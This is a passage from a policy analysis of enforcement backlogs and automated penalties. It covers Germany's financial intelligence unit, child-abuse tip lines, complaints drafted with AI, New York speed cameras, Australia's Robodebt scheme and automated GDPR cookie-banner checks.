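German banks send their reports to the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), which analyses them and passes on those that may interest the police, prosecutors or other authorities. In June 2017 the government moved the unit from the federal police to the customs service. Staff shortages and poor software followed, according to Couvée's *German FIU Clears STR Backlog, Though Problems Persist*. The government told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that banks could send reports by fax until mid-November 2017, and that employees had to type them into the new system. The National reported in 2018 that the unit's 165 full-time employees expected more than 70,000 new reports that year, about two per employee each working day, on top of a backlog of 20,000. Some reports took six months to reach the police.

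| Date | Reports waiting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Over 30,000 | The FIU finished processing them by July 2018 |
| August 2019 | Over 46,000, according to the press | |
| September 2021 | None, according to the finance minister, Olaf Scholz | |
| February 2022 | None, according to the FIU's management | |
| December 2022 | Over 100,000, according to the press | The head of the FIU resigned |

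The 2019 figure comes from *Germany raids its own financial intelligence authority over backlog*, by the law firm Freshfields. Opposition members of parliament recalled the two assurances in a question printed in the federal government's reply, *Missstände bei der Financial Intelligence Unit*. In early 2022 the unit's head, Christof Schulte, credited a new risk-based approach, according to Freshfields' *How the FIU’s innovation and risk-based approach are tackling money laundering* (2022). PYMNTS's *Backlog Forces Resignation of Germany’s Anti-Money Laundering Head* reports that Schulte resigned that December, after it emerged that the government had kept a large backlog from the international body that sets standards against money laundering. Some of the reports were more than two years old. The unit may have treated reports as dealt with once it had ranked them too low to analyse, which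 would explain the contradiction.

A task force then worked through old reports. By mid-2023 it had processed 58,288 and sent 26,388 of them, or 45%, to law enforcement, according to a Handelsblatt article reposted by finance4uuu (2023). If the FIU had ranked reports well, the ones it left unprocessed would have been mostly worthless, so this is a poor result for its triage. But a referral does not prove a crime, and prosecutors later drop nearly all such cases. Of the 41,743 outcome notices that prosecutors' offices sent the FIU in 2025, about 4% concerned an indictment, a judgment or another court decision, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026). If the same share had applied to the task force's referrals, about 1,050 of them would have led to such an outcome, and probably fewer because of the delay.

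The FIU learns through the prosecutors' notices what became of its referrals. It points out that a dropped laundering case may still have helped an investigation into the underlying crime.

Delay is especially harmful under German law. A bank that reports a suspicious payment must hold it while the FIU has three days to block it. If the bank hears nothing in that time, it may release the payment, even if nobody has read the report.

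Parliament responded by writing the risk-based approach into law. According to the Bundestag's summary, the 2023 bill focuses the unit on money laundering and terrorist financing. In 2024 the FIU and its partner agencies agreed on criteria for filtering incoming reports automatically. The number of reports also fell for a time. According to Vedrenne, in *German FIU Rights Ship, Reconciles with Law Enforcement*, banks and other firms filed 320,000 reports in 2023, 4% fewer than the year before, and the unit's new head attributed the drop to an emphasis on quality. The number fell to 265,708 in 2024.

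The number of reports the FIU received rose by 41% to 374,693 in 2025, while the number of analyses it passed on fell by 24%, from 87,731 to 67,024. Digital-only banks sent 29% of the reports, up from 13% a year earlier. The unit passed on about 33 analyses for every 100 reports it received in 2024 and about 18 in 2025. This ratio is a rough measure because one analysis can draw on several reports.

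### Tips about child abuse from online platforms

US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they find on their services, but not to search for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. Its staff try to work out where the suspect or victim is and send the tip to the police there, often in another country. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a change that let platforms combine many reports about one viral image, so the lower count doesn't mean that abuse fell by nearly half.

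The Stanford Internet Observatory reported in 2024 that police could not reliably tell which tips from platforms to pursue first. Two tips may look identical, each describing one image uploaded by one account, even though one suspect shared the image in outrage and the other is abusing a child. Platforms often left out details that would distinguish the two cases. An officer with time for one tip in ten may have to choose almost at random.

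Automated detection adds a legal obstacle. Police can generally open a reported file without a warrant if a platform employee has already looked at it, but they may need one if only software has examined it. A federal appeals court required a warrant in 2021 for images that Google's software had matched to known material, though other courts have disagreed. A platform that replaces human moderators with AI can therefore send more tips while making each one more work to investigate.

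### Complaints written with AI

Complaining to a public body used to take time and some knowledge of the rules, which limited the number of complaints much as the cost of filing limits reports in Takáts's model. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected cases in which AI appears to have removed that barrier. They used a language model to search for surges in demand in 12 countries, and a person checked every case. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable source that attributed the change to AI.

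Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 in 11 jurisdictions passed screening. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them. In 87% of cases, people had used chatbots to write legally sophisticated text and submitted it themselves. Requests grew longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

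The collection shows that officials in many places believe AI is adding to their work. It cannot show how common the problem is, because Schmitz and colleagues collected only positive cases. It also cannot show how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some increases began before the release of ChatGPT. Officials may also find it easier to blame AI than their own failings. By contrast, *What are people complaining about?*, from England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, linked a steep rise in complaints to failing services and a loss of public confidence. The Ombudsman put the overall increase at 33%, and complaints about benefits and tax rose by 65%.

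Consumer finance is the closest of these examples to the oversight of firms. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial companies. In *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, the service welcomes clear submissions written with AI but describes others that are needlessly long, hide the point, or cite invented laws and past decisions. Somebody has to check each citation, so one bad complaint can take longer to handle than several good ones. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported in November 2026 that British public bodies were dealing with more and longer complaints without extra budget.

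Governments had responded in 56% of the 84 cases. The quickest option is to make filing harder. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation from some internet addresses. Fees deter people with bad claims, but they also deter poor people with good ones. Takáts's fee avoids most of this problem because it falls on banks, which file in bulk and could get the money back as a group.

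A fee that the agency refunds when it upholds the complaint would be better targeted at weak complaints. Suppose the fee is £35 and a successful complaint is worth £100. Someone with an 80% chance of success expects to gain £73, while someone with a 10% chance expects to lose £21.50. Complainants would have to pay the £35 in advance, and a chatbot that told everyone they had a strong case would make the fee less effective at deterring weak complaints.

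Identity checks help against organised campaigns by letting an agency limit how many requests one person can make, but they don't stop someone from sending a 4,000-page letter. Structured forms can help with length. Germany has applied this idea to bank reports since March 2026, when its system began rejecting those with missing mandatory fields. Redesigning a service can take years, so Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments check now which services are most exposed.

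Agencies can also use AI to process requests. They did so in a quarter of the cases, mostly for a single step such as sorting public comments. Letting AI decide requests is harder. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, describes serious doubts about the accuracy and public acceptance of such decisions, and the law often restricts them. Schmitz and colleagues consider a collapse of services unlikely and describe the effects so far as moderate.

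### What triage missed and who paid for it

According to PayTechLaw, Germany's automatic filter let the FIU concentrate on complex cases, but the unit's 2025 report gave no information on misjudgements. A document that the Bundestag (2023) published before the law passed contains an objection that the unit might consider only reports above a certain value if cost-effectiveness guided the filter.

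A fraud that the FIU later analysed, which investigators called Operation Chargeback, shows why that would be risky. It took more than €300 million from 4.3 million credit card holders in 193 countries, or about €70 each. The fraud ran for years even though banks and others had filed several hundred reports. A filter based on payment size would have missed nearly all of the payments, and the pattern was visible only when the reports were combined.

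Triage works better in the United States when the task is narrow and urgent. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program helps victims of online fraud recover money before it disappears. In fiscal 2025 it handled 392 referrals covering $362.6 million, and its partners froze half of that. Teams in 94 federal districts also meet regularly to pick out usable reports, and they seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years, according to the IRS. These teams read selectively, so their results provide little information about the reports they passed over.

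Those who send reports are mostly not the ones harmed when the reports go unread. A bank has done its duty once it files, whether or not anyone reads the report. An old FinCEN estimate cited by Takáts puts the work at between half an hour and three hours per suspicious activity report, so the 2025 reports would have required roughly 1,200 to 7,200 full-time employees. Banks can pass that cost on to their customers, including some who are the subject of reports that nobody will ever check. The people harmed most are fraud victims whose money leaves on the fourth day and children whose abuser is reported in one of many similar tips waiting in a queue.

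Consumer complaints differ from bank reports and platform tips because the person who files one is also waiting for an answer. At Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), complainants wait an average of 67 days before anyone assesses their complaint, according to PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*. Because all complaints join the same queue, a submission of hundreds of pages also delays people who wrote short, accurate letters.

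## Automated penalties: traffic cameras and Australia's Robodebt

An ombudsman has to assess a complaint before deciding it, and most of the regulators described so far have to review a flag before they can punish anyone. A regulator could avoid a backlog of reviews by applying a penalty to each flag automatically under a preset rule. Surat's emissions market worked this way, and the notices the IRS sends when a return doesn't match an employer's records come close.

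In the earlier worked example, automatic fines could deter violations but would also fall on some lawful firms. If the regulator fined every firm its AI monitor flagged, a violator's chance of a fine would rise from 10% to 90%, but a lawful firm would face a 10% chance too. Violating would therefore add only 80 percentage points to the risk. With 50,000 to gain from a violation, the fine would have to exceed 62,500 to make compliance the better choice.

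But once every firm complied, the regulator would still fine 1,000 of them by mistake. If they all appealed, it could hear only 200 of the appeals a year. Automation moves review from before the penalty to after it, which saves work only if few people have reason to appeal. Speed cameras in New York City seem to meet that condition, but Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, did not.

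### From a radar reading to a $50 fine

New York City runs more than 2,200 speed cameras near schools, the most of any US city. The city transport department's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2024 Report* (2024) describes how they work. If the radar detects a vehicle going more than 10 miles per hour over the limit, the camera photographs it and its licence plate. A trained technician reviews the case and rejects it if bad weather or other interference prevents them from verifying the reading. Otherwise, the city sends the registered owner a $50 penalty notice, and may add $25 if the owner doesn't pay within 30 days. Owners can contest the notice before an administrative law judge online, by mail or in person.

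A technician still looks at every case, but only to confirm the reading, and does not decide whether the driver deserves a fine or how large it should be. The owner is liable whoever was driving. A speeding summons from a police officer carries a much heavier penalty, with a fine of $90 to $600, a surcharge and points on the driver's licence. Those summonses fell by 39% from their 2019 level, while the cameras went from operating during weekday hours to running day and night.

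The city issued about 18 million camera tickets between 2014 and 2023. If owners had contested just 1% of them, judges would have had 180,000 cases. Most owners probably have little to dispute, and contesting a $50 ticket is seldom worth the trouble, even for innocent owners. A low rate of appeals would therefore not prove that the tickets were accurate.

### Fewer crashes near the cameras

*Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths*, a systematic review of studies up to 2010, found that speeds and crashes fell in every study it covered. The studies were too varied and their methods too weak to establish the size of the reductions.

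New York's programme has since provided better evidence, because the city switched its cameras on at different times. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) uses this staggered rollout to separate the cameras' effect from citywide trends. Collisions near the cameras fell by about 5% a month and injuries by about 2.5%, for total drops of 30% and 16% over the first seven months. Rutgers University's *STUDY* (2025), a press summary of the research, reports that speeding violations dropped sharply from the second month, after the first tickets would have reached drivers. It also notes that the research covered only police-reported crashes in one city's school zones.

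Other estimates for New York are smaller. A study of the programme's expansion from 2019 to 2021 found 14% fewer crashes, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deployment of Fixed Speed Cameras in New York City Reduced Traffic Crashes* (2025). The city compared roads where it had installed cameras in 2022 with similar roads and found 14% fewer injuries and deaths. By law, the city has to put cameras where speed and crash records suggest they will do most good. Places that have just had a bad year tend to improve anyway, which can exaggerate a camera's effect. The size of the benefit is therefore still uncertain, though there is little doubt that the cameras help.

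The effect on speeding is larger. The city says violations at camera locations have fallen by an average of 94% since the programme began. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) reports that in San Francisco, the share of vehicles going at least 10 miles per hour over the limit fell by 79% at 33 sites after a year of cameras.

This is the reverse of enforcement swamping. Nearly every speeding car that passes a working camera gets a ticket, however many others are speeding. As drivers slow down, each camera produces fewer tickets for technicians to check. Kleiman's car park needed extra ticket-writers for a while before violations fell, but the cameras had enough capacity from the start.

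### Drivers who keep speeding

In New York, 74% of vehicles that get a camera ticket get no more than two in a year. The fine stays at $50 however many tickets a vehicle gets, and camera tickets carry no licence points. A driver who collects 16 tickets in a year owes $800 and can keep driving. The Queensland results suggest that the lack of points may matter more than the low fine.

A 2026 New York State law aimed at these drivers will require owners who get 16 camera tickets in 12 months to fit a device that stops the car from exceeding the speed limit (Sussman 2026, *Super-Speeder Law Takes One Big Leap Forward*). A city bill would start the programme in May 2027 and fine owners $1,500 to $2,500 if they fail to install the device and then get another ticket. Owners could contest the order but not the tickets behind it, which they would already have had a chance to challenge. As of late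 November 2026, most council members had not signed on to the bill (Kuntzman 2026, *Cycle of Rage*).

The design is sensible. Small automatic fines deal with most drivers and build a record that identifies the few who need a stronger response. But that stronger response runs into the usual enforcement problems. When an owner refuses the device, the state can revoke the registration only if the car is registered in New York, and 32% of drivers with more than 16 tickets have out-of-state plates. The city has not yet decided how it will hold hearings or make those drivers comply. Streetsblog Empire State's *DOT to Albany* also points to unreadable plates, which let drivers escape the cameras altogether.

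### How Robodebt turned annual pay into fortnightly earnings

People on Australian income support report their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the government's welfare office, and that fortnight's payment depends on them. Employers report pay to the tax office, which gave Centrelink a total for the year. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, checked the fortnightly reports against the annual total.

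The software divided a person's pay for the year by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, Centrelink asked the person to explain. Without evidence to the contrary, it treated the difference as undeclared income and demanded repayment of the benefits.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July, when the Australian tax year starts, until December. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings. To simplify the real rules, assume the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

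| | July–December (13 fortnights) | January–June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Pay per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged pay | not on benefits | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | none | A$450 |

The supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. Centrelink could add a 10% recovery fee if she did not reply, bringing the total to A$6,435. She owes nothing, and every figure she and her employer reported was correct.

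*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), describes a woman, Ms H, who left a job in November 2010 and then claimed benefits. The tax office's records showed her working there all year, so Centrelink demanded A$5,874.53, which was later cut to zero. Mr S, a security guard, confirmed his annual income online because the figure was right, and did not realise that Centrelink would average it. His debt of A$3,777.43 was also cut to zero after he gave details of his earnings.

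Averaging would have worked for people with steady pay, but few people on benefits have it. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who analysed official data for the later public inquiry into the scheme, reported on Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, the share with stable income over a year ranged from less than 3% on youth payments to 5–10% on parenting payments.

### Notices without review

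Centrelink had matched its records with the tax office's since 2004 and found about 300,000 mismatches a year. Each mismatch was a reason to investigate, but like many agencies, Centrelink had too few staff to follow up every one. Staff ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000, or one in 15. They could use legal powers to get pay records directly from employers.

Robodebt eliminated most of the work that had limited how many cases Centrelink could review. Software sent the letters, recipients entered their own earnings online, and Centrelink stopped using its powers to request earnings information from employers. The agency planned about 783,000 interventions for the 2016–17 financial year, 39 times the previous number. In 2016 it sent debt notices under the new system to 126,571 people, although the full rollout began only in September.

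The number could grow so fast because recipients now had to disprove the debt. Some debts went back to 2010–11, although the tax office tells people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. Mr S's former employer had gone out of business. Ms H's had changed hands several times, and Centrelink told her she was responsible for getting the payslips. Some letters went to old addresses, so people first learned of the debt from a collection agency. Anyone who did not reply got a debt based on averaged income.

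About 20% of the people Centrelink contacted turned out to have no debt. Glenn rejected calling this an error rate because the old manual process had produced a similar figure. But the 20% covers only people who explained the mismatch. People who never got the letter, could not find their payslips or gave up were counted as owing real debts, so the figure is a poor measure of how many debts were false. Glenn criticised Centrelink for never modelling how many debts were too high.

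He was nonetheless satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information Centrelink had, and the scheme continued. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for Cabinet. The proposal mentioned neither averaging nor official advice that averaging was unlawful. The Commission cleared four other people and referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

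Tribunals also ruled against averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme continued despite those rulings, and the government conceded that averaging was unlawful only when a test case in the Federal Court forced it to in 2019.

### The cost of the false debts

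The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to cancel the debts, refund the money and pay a further A$112 million. The judge called the affair a "massive failure of public administration". One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded repayment of a debt she says he did not owe.

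The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that averaging broke social security law and often gave wrong results. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Its 57 recommendations included a clear way to seek review of any automated decision, a plain explanation of how the system works, and publication of its rules so independent experts could check them. The commission also recommended that Centrelink not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows collection.

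Lawyers for the victims appealed against the 2021 settlement, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. The government is now giving each case the individual attention that the scheme was meant to avoid. Administering the payments may cost up to A$60 million more, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and people who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share the money and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which is over three times what it collected.

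### When a penalty can follow automatically

A speed camera measures the offence itself. Robodebt had accurate data on annual pay, but a person's legal entitlement to benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Better data matching would not have helped, because the data did not include fortnightly earnings.

The speeding rule also needs no judgement once the reading is confirmed. Working out what a casual worker earned in one fortnight six years ago may mean comparing payslips with bank statements, and although software can do the sums, a person has to decide which records to believe.

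Mistakes also have to be easy to contest. When New York issues a speed camera ticket, it already holds the photograph and the speed reading. Centrelink had the power to get payroll records but left that job to the people it sent notices to, who had no such power. If it had kept the burden of proof, the cost of each investigation would have limited the number of notices, as it did before 2015.

Finally, a wrong ticket in New York costs an owner only $50, while the average Robodebt demand was about 55 times as much (converted at US$0.67 to the Australian dollar). Small penalties can work when detection is nearly certain, but only if the gain from the violation is also small. Surat avoided this limit by charging for each missing kilogram, so the fine grew with the breach.

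These conditions would not have been enough without a law authorising the penalty. New York's legislature approved the cameras and set the rules, and Surat's regulator needed a new legal framework before sensor readings could support a fine. Robodebt's designers had advice that they needed a change in the law but went ahead without one.

Financial incentives can also distort automated enforcement. NYC DOT warns that contractors who take a share of ticket revenue have a reason to issue more tickets, and that a safety programme funded by fines may come to depend on violations. The Australian government adopted Robodebt as a budget measure, so each wrong debt that went unchallenged looked like a saving.

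### Which duties of firms qualify

Some duties of firms are much closer to a speed limit than others.

| Duty | What software can record | What it cannot settle | Automatic penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a report by a deadline | Whether and when it arrived | Whether an outage or emergency excuses the delay | Yes |
| Display a required notice | Whether the notice is on the page | Whether the law covers this firm | Yes, after a warning |
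| Treat job applicants fairly | Selection rates for different groups | Whether there is a lawful reason for a gap | No |
| Keep a product reasonably safe | Incidents and test results | Whether the firm took enough care | No |

Late filing is the easiest breach to penalize automatically because the regulator's own system records it. A preset fee for each day of delay would probably have handled most of the SEC's 84 late-filing cases in fiscal 2025, with staff hearing only the disputes.

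Software that looks for missing notices might check the wrong page or flag a firm that is too small for the rule to apply. Giving firms a warning and a few weeks to respond would catch most such errors, since a firm can send a link or a headcount in minutes. But the regulator would need to know that the warning arrived. Centrelink sent letters to old addresses, and people who never received them could not respond. Keeping an official contact address for each firm would be an easy precaution.

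A regulator could most easily repeat Robodebt when policing unfair treatment. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women. Software can calculate that gap exactly, but the gap alone does not show whether the applicants were equally qualified or whether the tool caused the difference. If the regulator fined every firm with a gap that size and left it to the firm to prove its innocence, it would again be treating an accurate number as proof of something the number does not measure. The gap is still a good reason to investigate, which is how Centrelink used income mismatches before 2015.

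Safety duties are harder still to enforce automatically, because a dangerous product may cause no recorded harm for years. A regulator could automate penalties for the mechanical requirements, such as the deadline for submitting test results. If late reports took up 50 of its 200 reviews a year, automation would free a quarter of its review capacity for judging whether products are safe. If the regulator cut staff instead, firms could avoid every automatic fine by filing worthless reports on time.

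## Automated checks of consent banners and website design in Europe

Displaying a required notice is among the easiest duties for software to check, and cookie banners in Europe have tested this on a large scale. Websites there need a visitor's consent before they place non-essential cookies, small files that let advertisers track people across the web. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, refusing must be as easy as accepting. Each country's data protection authority enforces the rules. Researchers, campaigners and some authorities now use software to check banners on thousands of websites. This is the closest precedent for automated checks on companies' AI products, because both require one program to test another from the outside.

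### How software checks a banner

In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) used a crawler, a program that opens web pages automatically. It searched each page for boxes that could be banners, such as those on top of other content. A language model then checked whether the text was about cookies, and another model sorted the buttons into types such as accept, reject and settings. The crawler tried the options, recorded which cookies the site placed after each one, and separated advertising and analytics cookies from essential ones.

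In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) adapted the tool to the languages of 30 countries. When it flags a missing reject button, it is right 91.5% of the time, but it finds only 65.2% of the banners that lack one. If 6,000 of 10,000 banners had no reject button, the tool would raise about 4,300 flags, some 360 of them false. At half an hour per flag, one lawyer could check them all in a little over a year. That workload is manageable, but the steps after review take more resources.

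Other deceptive designs, such as fake countdown timers and hidden charges, are harder to classify. They mislead people or push them into choices that benefit the company. Rossi and Parkin describe tools that combine image recognition with text analysis, and newer ones that rely on large language models. One official who tried a language model was surprised that it found more possible deceptive designs than the staff had. Another practitioner's tool had wrongly flagged information as missing.

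### What the scans found

Bouhoula and colleagues examined 97,000 websites popular in the EU and found that 56.7% of cookie notices offered no way to refuse. Among sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably collected data after a refusal, and 73.4% of sites collected it when the visitor had not touched the notice. Dimova and colleagues cite the study's overall result as 72.2% of websites breaking at least one GDPR requirement. This is slightly below 73.4%, so the two figures presumably cover different sets of sites.

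Banners have improved since the law took effect. Dimova and colleagues replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites and followed the 2,479 that had a banner throughout. The share of these sites offering both an accept and a reject button rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. The archives missed nearly half the banners that a manual check found, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

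Researchers disagree about how much enforcement has improved compliance. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, scanned about 254,000 websites in 31 countries and judged only 15% minimally compliant. They found little evidence that fines or official guidance had affected compliance, while the choice of banner supplier explained 18% of the variation. Dimova and colleagues found more compliance in countries whose authorities had handled more cookie cases, and especially in those that had published guidance. They also found that compliance jumped in France after December 2021, when the French authority, CNIL, penalised Google and Meta for not offering a reject button alongside the accept button. By March 2022, 16% more French sites were compliant, and another 22% were by September.

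The French evidence is stronger because it covers the same sites before and after a penalty, although one of the study's authors works for CNIL. The country comparison is weaker because countries that care more about privacy may have both active authorities and better banners.

### Automated complaints from noyb

The campaign group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, used software to scan websites and draft a legal complaint for each one in breach. A lawyer reviewed the site, and noyb sent the company the draft with instructions for fixing the banner. If the company did not comply fully within a grace period, noyb filed the complaint with an authority.

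| | First round, from May 2021 | Second round, from March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites warned | 516 | 270 |
| Grace period | 30 days | 60 days |
| Violations fixed in that time | 42% | 24% |
| Companies that did not fully comply | 82% | 80% |
| Formal complaints | 422 | 226 |

The first round led to 456 complaints, including cases against large platforms, which noyb had reviewed by hand. The group had planned to scan and warn up to 10,000 websites within a year, but it warned 786 in these two rounds. The figures come from noyb (2021), *More Cookie Banners to go* (noyb, 2022) and noyb's *Final round of "One Trust" cookie banners*.

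About one company in five complied fully after only a warning, the same share as in the worked example's hypothetical letter campaign. Many others corrected part of the problem. In the first round, 68% removed pre-ticked boxes, which the EU's highest court had already ruled invalid, while 42% added a reject button and only 18% made it as easy to withdraw consent as to give it. Some firms told noyb that they wanted a clear ruling before changing anything else, or that they feared losing out to competitors who ignored the rules.

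The fall from 42% to 24% has two plausible causes. Many sites had improved without being contacted, so those left for the second round probably belonged to companies less willing to change. By then, companies could also have noticed that no authority had decided any of the first complaints.

Other sites did improve, but not only because of noyb. Dimova and colleagues found that among sites using OneTrust, the banner software that noyb targeted, the share with a reject button rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. During that time, OneTrust also changed its default settings and the French penalties were imposed.

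### Five years in the queue

Schrems expected the first decisions by the end of 2021, but noyb was still waiting for one in August 2022, when it filed its second round of complaints. About half of the first complaints went through Austria's small authority, which had to pass many of them to other countries. The authorities set up a joint taskforce to coordinate their response, and it published its conclusions in January 2023.

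A complaint about the consent banner of VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, was almost five years old when Belgium's data protection authority agreed to examine whether the banner was lawful (Belgian DPA, 2026). The complaint dates from August 2021 and reached Belgium from Austria in 2023. The Belgian authority proposed to dismiss it as abusive because the complainant had been a trainee at the privacy group noyb, which seemed to have directed the complaint itself. A Brussels court had found a similar abuse in another noyb case. Austria objected, and in May 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, ruled that there had been no abuse. The Belgian authority agreed to examine the banner in July 2026.

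The dispute arose from the requirement for a real complainant, which noyb could not meet through automation. European law lets a group represent a person whose rights a website has violated, so a scanner's finding is not enough on its own. The Belgian authority dismissed 16 other complaints from the project in 2025, and nobody appealed.

Results elsewhere were mixed. noyb's public case list, *Cookie Banners*, includes 20 second-round complaints that were just over four years old. Eleven were still pending. Of the other nine, noyb had won one, partly won three, withdrawn three because the company complied, and listed two under other outcomes. These 20 may not be typical, but first-round complaints also remain open after more than five years.

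### How often a case ends in a fine

From 2018 to 2023, 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities ended in a fine, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), which draws on EDPB statistics. The rate ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia. By Becker's condition, at the average rate a fine would have to be about 77 times the firm's gain from the violation to deter it, even if every violation reached an authority.

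The authorities' annual report gives a more favourable picture. The authorities imposed about €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), although Ireland accounted for nearly half of that, almost entirely through one decision against TikTok. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* reports that joint procedures for cross-border cases rose from 982 to 1,299 in a year, and that 572 of them led to final decisions. The EDPB also considers it progress that national authorities settled their differences that year without a binding ruling.

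Neither set of figures measures the probability of a sanction well. The total value of fines depends on a few huge cases, and the 1.3% leaves out cases in which an authority made a firm correct the problem without fining it. Slovakia had the highest fine rate, but Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* reports that it imposed 542 fines in 2025 worth only €468,953 altogether, or about €865 each.

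Countries with higher fine rates do not have better banners either. Denmark had the highest share of banners with a reject option in 2024, at 61%, and no recorded cookie fines. France issued fines in only 0.10% of its data protection cases, but its cookie fines totalled €645 million. In France, 42% of banners had a reject option, about the same as in Slovakia. A few large, well-publicised fines may influence more firms than many small ones.

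Authorities often blame a lack of resources. In September 2025 Austria's authority announced that budget cuts would force it to restrict its work, according to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints also reached record levels in many countries that year, and MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints* links the rise to AI. But noyb argues that the problem is a lack of will, because the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% over four years without a significant increase in fines. As a group whose work is litigation, noyb has an interest in that argument, but extra money clearly does not automatically lead to penalties.

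The group's record suggests that choosing cases carefully matters more than filing many. Its litigation led to €1.69 billion in fines from 2018 to 2023, about 40% of the European total. Almost €1.6 billion of the €1.69 billion came from two cases against Meta.

### From a detected pattern to a proven violation

Rossi and Parkin interviewed nine practitioners, who described enforcement in seven steps: advising businesses, sweeping many sites, screening the results, gathering more information, establishing a violation, taking action, and checking that the firm made the required changes. Software helps most with sweeps and screening. The later steps increasingly depend on evidence that a scanner cannot collect.

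A crawler can find the message "only two left" on thousands of online shops, but whether it is misleading depends on how many items each shop has in stock. To check a shop, the regulator first has to find out who runs it, which owners often hide, and may need a certified document from the website registry to prove it. It then has to request the stock records or inspect the premises. Finally, a lawyer has to explain why the message breaks a particular article of law, and for many designs there are too few court rulings to make the answer obvious.

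The evidence also has to hold up if challenged in court. Practitioners wanted time-stamped screenshots and recordings, and a procedure that the company's experts could repeat. The choice of browser can affect which cookies a test finds. Most academic tools do not record when they collected their data, so an investigator may have to collect it again, much as inspectors in Surat had to take manual samples.

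A missing reject button is one of the few violations clear enough for software to check against the law. Even so, national authorities have disagreed about whether accept and reject must appear on the same screen. Bouhoula and colleagues also warn that a person must confirm each violation before a court or authority relies on it.

The larger bottleneck is choosing which cases to pursue. An official at a consumer agency told Rossi and Parkin that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". Agencies therefore run campaigns against one practice or industry at a time. In some countries they must be able to show that they did not single out a business unfairly. The same official worried that agencies might pursue whatever is easiest to detect and neglect subtler, perhaps more harmful designs.

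Nine interviews cannot represent every European regulator, and these took place in early 2025, before the latest language models were released. Better models could draft the legal argument and organise the evidence, but someone with the legal power to demand a shop's stock records would still have to obtain them.

### Warnings, with and without a threat

Warnings have worked much better for Britain's regulator than for noyb. In January 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that it would bring Britain's 1,000 most popular websites into line with the cookie rules. By December, according to the ICO (2025), 415 had passed its checks without any intervention and another 564 had passed after it contacted them. Only 17 needed a preliminary enforcement notice, and 21 still failed. SCL's *ICO issues online tracking strategy update* reported that the number passing reached 992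 in 2026, and the ICO had not fined any of the sites in the campaign.

Of the sites that first failed the ICO's checks, 96% corrected themselves, compared with about 20% of those that noyb warned. The comparison is rough, because the ICO checked three points while noyb demanded more, including an easy way to withdraw consent. But the ICO could fine companies itself, and it named a group small enough to follow up every failure. The ICO's approach resembles Kleiman's dynamic concentration, in which a credible threat against a limited group makes most punishment unnecessary.

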